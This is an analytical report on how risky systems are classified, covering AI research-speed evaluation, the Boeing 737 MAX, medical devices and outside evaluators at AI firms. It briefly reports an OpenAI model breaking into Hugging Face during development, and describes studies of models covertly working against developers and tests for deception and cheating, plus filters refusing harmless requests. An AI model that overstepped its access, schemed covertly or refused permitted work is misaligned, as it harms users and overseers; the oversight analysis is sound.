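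The ideal trial of automated research would compare two identical companies, one with AI and one without. Researchers can still run trials on individual tasks, which are better than asking people how much AI helps them. METR has run such trials with software developers and came away sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

### Many measures or one

Every method has its own errors, so evaluators often combine several. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, trends from earlier models and a few tests of its own.

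Agreement between measures, like layers of protection, is convincing only if their errors are independent. An evaluator could gain little from 212 benchmarks if most of them use questions with clear, checkable answers. The benchmark scores, the questionnaire and the interview also came from the same source, Anthropic.

A different kind of measure adds more than another benchmark would. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. On Cotra's assumptions, a real eightfold gain would nearly double overall progress, while a fourfold gain would raise it by only half. The amount of code therefore can't show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, but it is evidence of acceleration that doesn't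 depend on benchmark scores.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the shared measure of how far AI exceeds human ability, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

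Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the probabilities for four words were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

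Perplexity is an attractive measure because it takes few resources to compute and needs little elicitation. It also has no maximum score for models to reach, although improvements get smaller because no model can predict text perfectly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to an agreed limit could therefore keep improving its model that way.

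These objections seem to rule out using perplexity alone to set a class. Nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to help someone build a weapon, and the answer would change with every improvement in later training. Perplexity could still help regulators decide which models to examine more closely, as training compute does now.

### A test of the tests

A developer could find out how far to trust its tests by checking the conclusions it drew from them. After testing a model, the developer would record an upper limit on what anyone could get the model to do over the following year. A separate team would then spend the year trying to beat that limit, with much more money, newer tools and further training. If 60 limits all held, and the cases were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its limits were wrong.

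That result would largely settle the dispute in favour of people who want to classify by estimate, provided the study included models close to a threshold and tasks close to the real danger. If many of the limits failed, or failed by unpredictable amounts, the case for presuming the higher class would be much stronger. If they failed by small and fairly regular amounts, developers could use those amounts to set a safety margin. Anthropic lacked such data when it gave up its sixfold buffer in 2024.

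Anthropic has made a checkable prediction about automated research. On 10 November it expected its progress to be at least double the old rate. If measures that models have not saturated show a rate clearly below double a year later, the expectation was wrong. If they show a rate clearly above double, evaluators can look back and see which of the 2026 indicators gave the earliest reliable warning.

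Developers could get the first results on elicitation without waiting a year. They could use today's tools to retest models from 2024 and 2025 for which they still have the original test results. The models have not changed, so a higher score on the same tasks would show how much the first tests missed.

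## What each kind of misclassification costs

To choose a class, a developer or regulator needs to know the consequences of each kind of error as well as how often a test misses dangerous systems. Under-classifying a system can lead to an accident that deeper assurance would have prevented. Over-classifying it uses money, time and reviewers' attention on assurance the system did not need.

### The basic rule

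Let *p* be the chance that the stakes are high, *L* the loss that deeper assurance would prevent if they are, and *C* its extra cost. On average, deeper assurance saves *p* × *L* and costs *C*, so it is worth doing when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if it costs $3 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million when the stakes are high, it is worth doing when *p* is above 3%.

Someone who follows this rule will over-classify most of the time. At a 5% chance, 19 out of 20 deep reviews will turn out to be unnecessary, but the policy still saves money because the twentieth prevents a loss 33 times the cost of a review. A long list of reviews that found nothing is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is too cautious.

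*L* is only the part of the loss that deeper assurance would prevent. If a stricter review would stop a quarter of the accidents in the example, *L* falls to $25 million and the break-even chance rises to 12%.

The rule also does not account for who bears the loss. A company can gain from a lower classification while its neighbours bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk limits mostly reflect concern for total welfare, but that regulators can also build in fairness. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

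### Why uncertainty raises the expected loss

Suppose an engineer's best guess is that a failure would cost $1 million, and the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. The engineer thinks there is about a two in three chance that the true figure is within a factor of ten of this guess, between $100,000 and $10 million.

If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average loss is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which one standard deviation multiplies the loss. For a factor of ten, σ is 2.3 and the average is about 14 times the median. If the median loss is $1 million, the average loss is about $14 million.

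Suppose deeper assurance costs $5 million and would prevent the whole loss. Someone who plans for the typical loss of $1 million will refuse to buy it, even though it saves $14 million on average. In about three cases out of four, it will cost more than it saves, because the loss would have been less than $5 million. The average is high because losses above $100 million, which have only a 2% chance of happening, account for about 62% of the expected loss.

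This argument applies only if the best guess is a median. If the engineer's $1 million is already an average over good and bad cases, more uncertainty does not raise it. The result also depends heavily on how unsure the engineer claims to be. With an uncertainty factor of three, the average is less than twice the median, but with a factor of thirty it is about 325 times the median. As with safety integrity levels, the class can depend more on the stated uncertainty than on the estimate itself.

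### When a test should lower the class

A test can save most of the cost of deeper assurance if it reliably identifies the systems that need it. Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous, each dangerous system that does not get deeper assurance causes a loss of 100, and deeper assurance costs 3 per system. A free test wrongly flags 10% of the safe systems. The table gives the average cost per system.

| Policy | Loss from dangerous systems | Cost of deeper assurance | Total |
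|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper assurance for none | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Deeper assurance for all | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Follow a test that misses 30% of dangerous systems | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Follow a test that misses 60% of dangerous systems | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The first test is worth using, but relying on the second is worse than giving every system deeper assurance, so a good result on the second should not lower a system's class. The basic rule gives the same answer. Passing the first test lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 5% to 1.7%, which is below the break-even chance of 3%. Passing the second lowers it only to 3.4%, which is still above break-even. Such a test stops being useful for lowering a system's class once it misses more than about 53% of dangerous systems.

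False alarms matter much less than misses in this example. Flagging 20% of safe systems instead of 10% would add less than 0.3 to the total, while raising the miss rate from 30% to 60% would add almost 1.5.

A test that is too weak to justify lowering a system's class may still be good enough to justify raising it. Suppose only 1% of systems are dangerous, so it makes sense to start them in the lower class. If the test that misses 60% of dangerous systems flags one, that system has nearly a 4% chance of being dangerous, which justifies deeper assurance. AI developers could reasonably treat their tests this way while they don't know how much those tests miss. They would move a model up if it did well on a weapons test, but would not move it down just because it did badly.

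### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the low classification of a piece of flight-control software depended on an assumption about how pilots would behave. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to make the nose rise when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, without any command from the pilots.

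US aircraft makers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, pull back on the control column and correct the stabilizer. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

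Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, which moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but simulated no other problems. In both accidents, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS and also caused the captain's control column to shake and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the pilots' response.

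MCAS also became more powerful during development. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and increased the maximum it could move the stabilizer per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two uncorrected activations could now move the stabilizer to its limit.

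Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after this change, and its class stayed the same. But Boeing did not update its written safety assessment, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing considered high-speed flight the critical case, and it judged repeated activations no worse than one because it expected pilots to correct each one fully.

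Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond as expected. FAA guidance implied that pilots would recognise and counteract a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic".

### What the low class allowed

MCAS read one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Whether one sensor was enough depended on the severity class assigned to an MCAS failure. Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faulty sensors, in about 240 million flight-hours on 737s, or roughly one per 10 million hours.

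| Class of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight-hour | One sensor that fails once in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times better than required |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | About at the limit |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | Fails 100 times too often |

Besides limiting the rate of catastrophic failures, FAA guidance does not allow the failure of a single part to cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. Because the failure was classified as "major", Boeing also did not need the two detailed analyses, one of single faults and one of combinations of faults, that the higher classes would have required.

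On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered the MCAS software, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after takeoff, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

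The accident crews did not behave as Boeing had assumed, but recovery was possible. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach that solution.

Using a second sensor would probably have prevented both accidents. The left and right sensor readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so software that compared them could have detected the fault and kept MCAS off. Boeing's military tanker already had a version of MCAS that used at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down.

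### What other failures caused

The class did not cause everything that went wrong. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA (2020) identified seven problems and required a fix for each. The last column of the table gives a judgement about whether a higher class would have led Boeing to fix each problem before the accidents.

| Problem | Fix | Would a higher class have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares two | Very likely, and almost certainly in the catastrophic class |
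| It activated again and again | One activation per event | Probably, if the extra analysis had covered repeated activation |
| Repeated movements could overpower the pilots | A limit that leaves them enough control | Probably, for the same reason |
| Crews could not manage the failure | New or revised procedures, and training | Partly; the assumption about crews was a cause of the low class |
| The warning that the sensors disagreed did not work on many aircraft | Boeing made it standard | No, this was a separate software error |
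| A very rare computer fault needed a fast response from pilots | A monitor that shuts down false commands | Perhaps; it played no part in the accidents |
| A repair shop had wrongly calibrated the Lion Air sensor | An extra check after repairs | No, but a second sensor would have made the error far less dangerous |

Pilots also knew too little about the system. In March 2016, the month MCAS became more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Three years earlier, Boeing staff had planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked.

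These failures compounded the misclassification. If the FAA's engineers had known how powerful MCAS had become, they might have questioned its rating. But a lot of the harm came from the rating itself, because the rules allowed a system with that rating to rely on one sensor.

Deeper review cost little by comparison. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft a second time, which comes to $12 million at an assumed $200 an hour. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, close to the figure US transport officials used at the time, the 346 deaths represent a loss of about $3.5 billion. Nobody knew beforehand that MCAS was the dangerous function, so suppose the FAA had reviewed 20 functions this thoroughly, for $240 million. The reviews would have been worth the money if they had more than a 7% chance of preventing a loss on this scale.

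This leaves out what manufacturers would have spent, which could be several times as much. But a regulator can choose the 20 functions sensibly. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA check whether each "major" hazard that relies mainly on the crew's response could be catastrophic. That check would have picked out MCAS and is much cheaper than moving every major hazard up a class.

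### Treatments that arrive late or never

Over-classification can kill people too. Suppose a new implant would save 200 lives a year, and a higher class would delay it by two years. If the implant is safe, 400 people die because of the delay. Suppose also that a dangerous implant would kill 1,000 people before anyone withdrew it. The higher class then saves lives on average only if the chance of danger is above about 29%.

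If doctors already have a treatment that saves 190 of those 200 people, the delay leads to only 20 deaths, and the break-even chance falls to 2%. Deeper review of metal hip implants would likewise have done patients little harm, because surgeons had plenty of alternatives.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months longer in US approval than later ones, an increase of 34%. Stern estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, which suggests that some useful devices are never developed. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank once the FDA published clear guidelines. Regulators may therefore be able to avoid much of this delay without reducing the depth of assurance.

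Whether assurance is too deep overall depends on the product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared US and European rules for coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. In their model, US testing requirements were close to the level with the greatest total benefit, while Europe would have gained from more testing.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates how much risk of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept. The usual limit in a trial is 2.5%. The paper's best limit was around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and below 2% for prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of patients. These results depend on how the model values side effects and lost years of life, but they are a good argument against using one standard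 for every disease.

Extra trials can reveal that a device was over-classified, but if a company abandons the device because the trials cost too much, there are no results to reveal the error. Patients who would have benefited do not know about the device, and no hospital attributes their deaths to an over-strict class.

### Reviewers' time

When a regulator cannot quickly hire more experts, an unnecessary review does harm mainly by taking up time they could have spent finding dangerous systems. Suppose a team can examine ten systems a year in depth, and five of the 100 systems it oversees are dangerous. If the top class is narrow and contains ten systems, four of them dangerous, the team can examine all ten and find all four. A more cautious regulator widens the class to 40 systems, including all five dangerous ones. If the team cannot rank the 40 and picks ten at random, it can expect to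 find only one or two of the dangerous systems.

The FAA had this kind of shortage. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 FAA engineers in the office that oversaw all of Boeing's programmes, some of whom may have been new to the job. The 60,000 hours the agency later spent on the MAX would take 24 people about 15 months. The review's members thought more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

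A lot of paperwork did not make up for this. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the certification process included 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, none of which specifically addressed MCAS. This shows that a regulator can produce a large amount of evidence and still miss the most dangerous function. It does not prove that over-classification distracted the reviewers, because the subjects of all 88 papers may have deserved attention.

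### AI requests refused

Putting an AI model in a higher class usually means adding filters, which sometimes block harmless requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the effects of filters that Anthropic was developing against chemical and biological weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate on real user requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

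A rough calculation suggests how much that might matter. If users send 100 billion requests a year, the filters refuse an extra 380 million. At $2 of lost time and usefulness for each, the cost is $760 million a year, before the extra computing power. Suppose the filters protect against a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. They then pay for the refusals if they reduce the yearly chance of that pandemic by more than about 1 in 13,000. (The number of requests, the value of each and the cost of the pandemic are assumptions.)

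The average also doesn't show how unevenly refusals affect users. A lawyer or programmer may never trigger a biology filter, while a vaccine researcher may trigger it every day. If the filter delays one important medical discovery, the loss could be much more than $2 per refusal. If blocked attackers can switch to another company's unprotected model, the filter prevents less harm at the same cost. A developer can reduce the cost without lowering the model's class by making the filter more precise or exempting researchers it has vetted.

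### Can an extreme worst case justify any cost?

The basic rule seems to fail when the imagined disaster is big enough, because *C*/*L* approaches zero as *L* grows. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, a $1 million precaution pays for itself even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Nobody can reliably tell a chance that small from zero, so anyone who wanted a stricter class could get it by imagining a worse disaster.

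The economist Martin Weitzman formalized this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Some risks have fat tails, meaning that larger losses are only slightly less likely than smaller ones. Suppose the chance of losing more than *x* million dollars is 1/√*x*. Then there is a 10% chance of losing more than $100 million and a 1% chance of losing more than $10 billion. The average loss is infinite because the losses grow faster than their probability falls.

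Capping the possible loss makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the cap. In this example, it is about $200 million with a cap of $10 billion and about $20 billion with a cap of $100 trillion. Weitzman argued that the results of cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on assumptions about extreme outcomes that data cannot settle. He did not conclude that societies should spend without limit.

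William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that infinite losses appear only under special assumptions about both how fat the tail is and how much people value avoiding the very worst outcomes. This reply is strong for most products because the number of people they can harm is limited. An implant can harm only the people who receive it, and a failed safety function can harm only the people near the plant. The reply is weaker for an engineered disease, which could harm the whole population.

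Another reply is that precautions have worst cases too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and delay also create risks. The philosopher Neil Manson similarly argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the mere possibility that the precaution causes a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. For example, an AI filter might stop a terrorist from making a virus, but it might also stop a researcher from finding a treatment for one. Whoever decides whether to use the filter has to judge which outcome is more likely, as well as how bad the worst case would be.

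Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) would consider only realistic threats. A developer applying this condition would need to describe a credible path from a model's abilities to the harm, and could ignore disasters that are merely imaginable. This removes the most arbitrary cases, but the developer would still have to decide how much evidence makes a path credible, which is the hardest question for a capability that nobody has seen before.

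Nassim Taleb and colleagues defend strong precaution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), but only against ruin, meaning harm that spreads widely and cannot be undone. Ordinary losses average out over many decisions, but after ruin there are no later decisions to make up for it. If each of 1,000 decisions carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving all of them is only 37%, so a risk that looks acceptable once can be unacceptable when repeated. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, where an accident would be local. Many scientists reject applying it to the crops, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about which technologies it covers.

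These replies support treating different harms differently. For implants, valves and most aircraft parts, the loss has a clear upper limit and the basic rule works. For harms that could spread without limit, regulators do better to set a maximum acceptable probability and count repeated decisions against it. They can then compare precautions by how much each reduces the probability relative to its cost, without putting a price on the catastrophe. The maximum is still a value judgement, and it has to be high enough that someone can show a system meets it.

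### Facts that would shift the balance

The most useful fact to establish is how much harm deeper assurance prevents. Regulators often know what a review costs, but they seldom compare how similar products fare after deeper and lighter reviews. If a stricter class prevented a tenth of serious failures instead of half, the break-even chance would be five times higher. Regulators could measure the effect by randomly assigning some borderline products to deeper review and comparing their later records with those of the other borderline products.

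The faster regulators can correct a mistake, the stronger the case for a lower class. If they had stopped sales of vaginal mesh within a year of the first warning, fewer women would have been injured as a result of its low classification. Evidence that a harm is irreversible or can spread from one person to another favours a higher class.

The burden of the higher class can also change. Because AI developers can reuse safeguards, the break-even chance falls with each model they add. It rises if a better alternative is waiting, if the few available reviewers are busy with something more dangerous, or if the filters mostly block legitimate research.

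For AI, two measurements would help more than a better guess about the worst case. The first is the share of dangerous models that current tests miss, because the difference between missing 30% and missing 60% can determine whether passing a test should lower a model's class. The second is what users do after a filter blocks them. Filters prevent a large part of the loss if most people with harmful aims then give up. If most of them switch to an unprotected model instead, a developer would do more good by helping to protect that model too.

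## Who decides the class and what they stand to gain

A developer pays for deeper assurance, while patients, neighbours or the public suffer much of the harm if the class is set too low. Some people think this is reason enough for outsiders to set the class. Others would leave it to the developer, who knows the system best and sees problems that outsiders never see.

Outsiders who decide the class have interests too. People blame a regulator for a device that kills patients but seldom for one that arrives late, so regulators tend to favour higher classes. A private reviewer who wants the developer's next contract may favour lower ones. A nonprofit that takes no fee may have a similar incentive, because it usually needs the developer's permission to come back.

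### Who proposes, decides and overrules

| What the regime classifies | Who proposes the class | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial safety functions | The operator's project team | The operator, on an independent assessor's advice | A safety regulator, if it inspects |
| Medical devices in the US | The maker | The FDA | Senior FDA officials, then the courts |
| Medical devices in the EU | The maker | The maker for most of Class I; above that, an outside body must agree | National authorities and the European Commission |
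| Large AI models under EU law | The provider, which reports its training compute | The European Commission | The EU's courts |
| AI models under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies on competitors being as dangerous; no outsider |

Part 1 of IEC 61508 specifies how independent an industrial assessor must be. If the worst outcome is a minor injury, a colleague who did not do the work is enough. If very many people could die, the assessor must come from a separate organisation. For outcomes in between, the assessor must be more independent when the design is new or complex, or when the team has little experience with it.

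The worst consequence determines how independent the checkers must be for the hazard analysis and the choice of safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL determines this only for the later design work. Otherwise, a team that wrongly chose SIL 1 would get the lightest check on that choice.

Under European device law, makers apply the classification rules themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved and that the maker chooses and pays. If the maker and the notified body disagree about the class, the national authority decides. The weakness is in the lowest class, Class I, where a maker usually needs no notified body, so no outsider checks its classification before the device goes on sale.

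In the US, the FDA decides a medical device's class itself. It charges makers fees, but a maker who dislikes its decision cannot try another agency. Even when an agency has formal authority, the company it regulates may do much of the work. The FAA, for example, had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They also propose changes to the policy's thresholds, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer decides how to interpret the policy. This arrangement lets the company decide quickly, but the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for the company's revenue and can propose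 moving the threshold.

### Why a company may not declare a threshold crossed

If crossing a threshold triggers costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Let *D* be the cost of declaring a crossing, *d* the chance that outsiders would discover an undeclared one, and *P* the loss to the company if they did. A company that cared only about money would declare a crossing when *D* is less than *d* × *P*.

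Suppose a pause would cost $5 billion and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a crossing that the company kept quiet about. The company would then declare only if discovery would cost it more than $25 billion. (These figures are invented.)

This can happen without anyone lying. When the evidence is nearly balanced, staff who would have to stop their own project can sincerely ask for one more test or find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

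Anthropic's old policy attached such heavy consequences to its higher thresholds that the company had a motive not to declare that a model had reached them, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI reports that this incentive was one of Anthropic's two main reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The other was the problem of competitors who don't slow down.

GovAI considers three options that Anthropic had. Anthropic could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for reckless competitors, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its models. GovAI prefers the last option, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

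Making a declaration cheaper encourages candour. If declaring cost $100 million instead of $5 billion, the company in the example would declare whenever discovery would cost it more than $500 million. But the $4.9 billion it saves would have been spent on protection or lost by waiting until the model was safe. Better detection also encourages candour, without reducing protection. With an 80% chance of discovery, a company facing the full $5 billion pause would declare if discovery would cost it more than $6.25 billion.

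### Candour since the change

Anthropic has reported more bad news about itself since February. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and it corrected its earlier rating for weapons. In November it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

The less burdensome threshold may not have prompted that announcement. METR had published its study of Anthropic's research five days earlier, so outsiders already had good reason to think the company was at or near the threshold. Anthropic also made the announcement in a securities filing, and companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings. Both pressures would have encouraged disclosure under the old policy too.

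The company's public statements have also sounded more certain than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports, and left out the private version's caveat that the speedup might already be that large. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing the caveat would have been more candid and would not have hurt the company.

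It is harder to show that protection has held up. For a model past the threshold, Anthropic plans measures such as keeping full logs of its AI development and using AI to search them for problems. It promises to delay development and release, where needed, only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. GovAI expected a pause to cause much more alarm than a report in which a company admitted unacceptable risk but defended a release.

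Anthropic can still hold a model back by choice. In *USA*, a written question and answer in the UK Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the MP David Reed asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The government's reply did not comment on the pause. The policy left the decision to the company, which can also end the pause when it likes.

### When Anthropic must seek outside review

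Anthropic's policy makes outside review automatic only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, since the model counts only if "we conclude" that it has.

The requirement is circular because outside reviewers would be most useful for catching a model that Anthropic had wrongly placed below the threshold, but that mistake also removes the duty to invite them. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, so it did not have to arrange a review. METR later found it plausible that the July models had crossed it.

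The condition about redactions is better protected, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. None of them alone can prevent that finding.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, and it must approve the reviewers. This is the strongest check because it doesn't depend on the company's classification. But the review can be private, so the public might never learn that the reviewers disagreed.

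Staff are another check. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions and can object if the public version hides too much, though until July every employee with regular clearance saw the full report. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic's agreements with staff cannot forbid them from raising safety concerns. But they depend on the company for their pay, and many may own shares in it.

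Anthropic has done more than its policy requires, and METR reviewed several of its reports when no rule required it. The problem would matter most if relations worsened or the company came under financial pressure, because it could then stop inviting reviewers without breaking its policy.

Anthropic could fix this by copying IEC 61508 and basing the need for review on what would happen if its classification were wrong. A simpler change would be to require review whenever the company can't rule out a crossing. Under that rule, the caveat in the private August report would have been enough to require review.

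### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders who test only a finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's model breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere it runs a model.

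On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

Under the publishing terms quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) in a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

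How much the public loses to such redactions depends on the subject. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR found that the redactions took little away from readers' understanding. In its November study of research speed, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

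The missing evidence has led to a dispute with the British Parliament. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full study. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company, saying the material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

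Byrne's argument seems right. If lawmakers can't check an evaluator's reasoning even in confidence, they have to trust the evaluator, and not everyone does. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who have a financial stake in the company, or relatives, partners or housemates there, but it doesn't rule out those with friends there.

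Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners have more power because a bank cannot remove them and their agency can order it to change its practices.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work with the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

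| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
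| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |

Apollo Research faces tighter limits on what it can publish about OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain these limits in public as essential to the deal.

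Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so Transluce could not have published its findings about a model like that. However, its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management about them.

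None of these assessors decides whether a model is High or Critical. They can show that the evidence for a classification is weak, but OpenAI's leaders decide how to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on real decisions.

### From invitation to legal power

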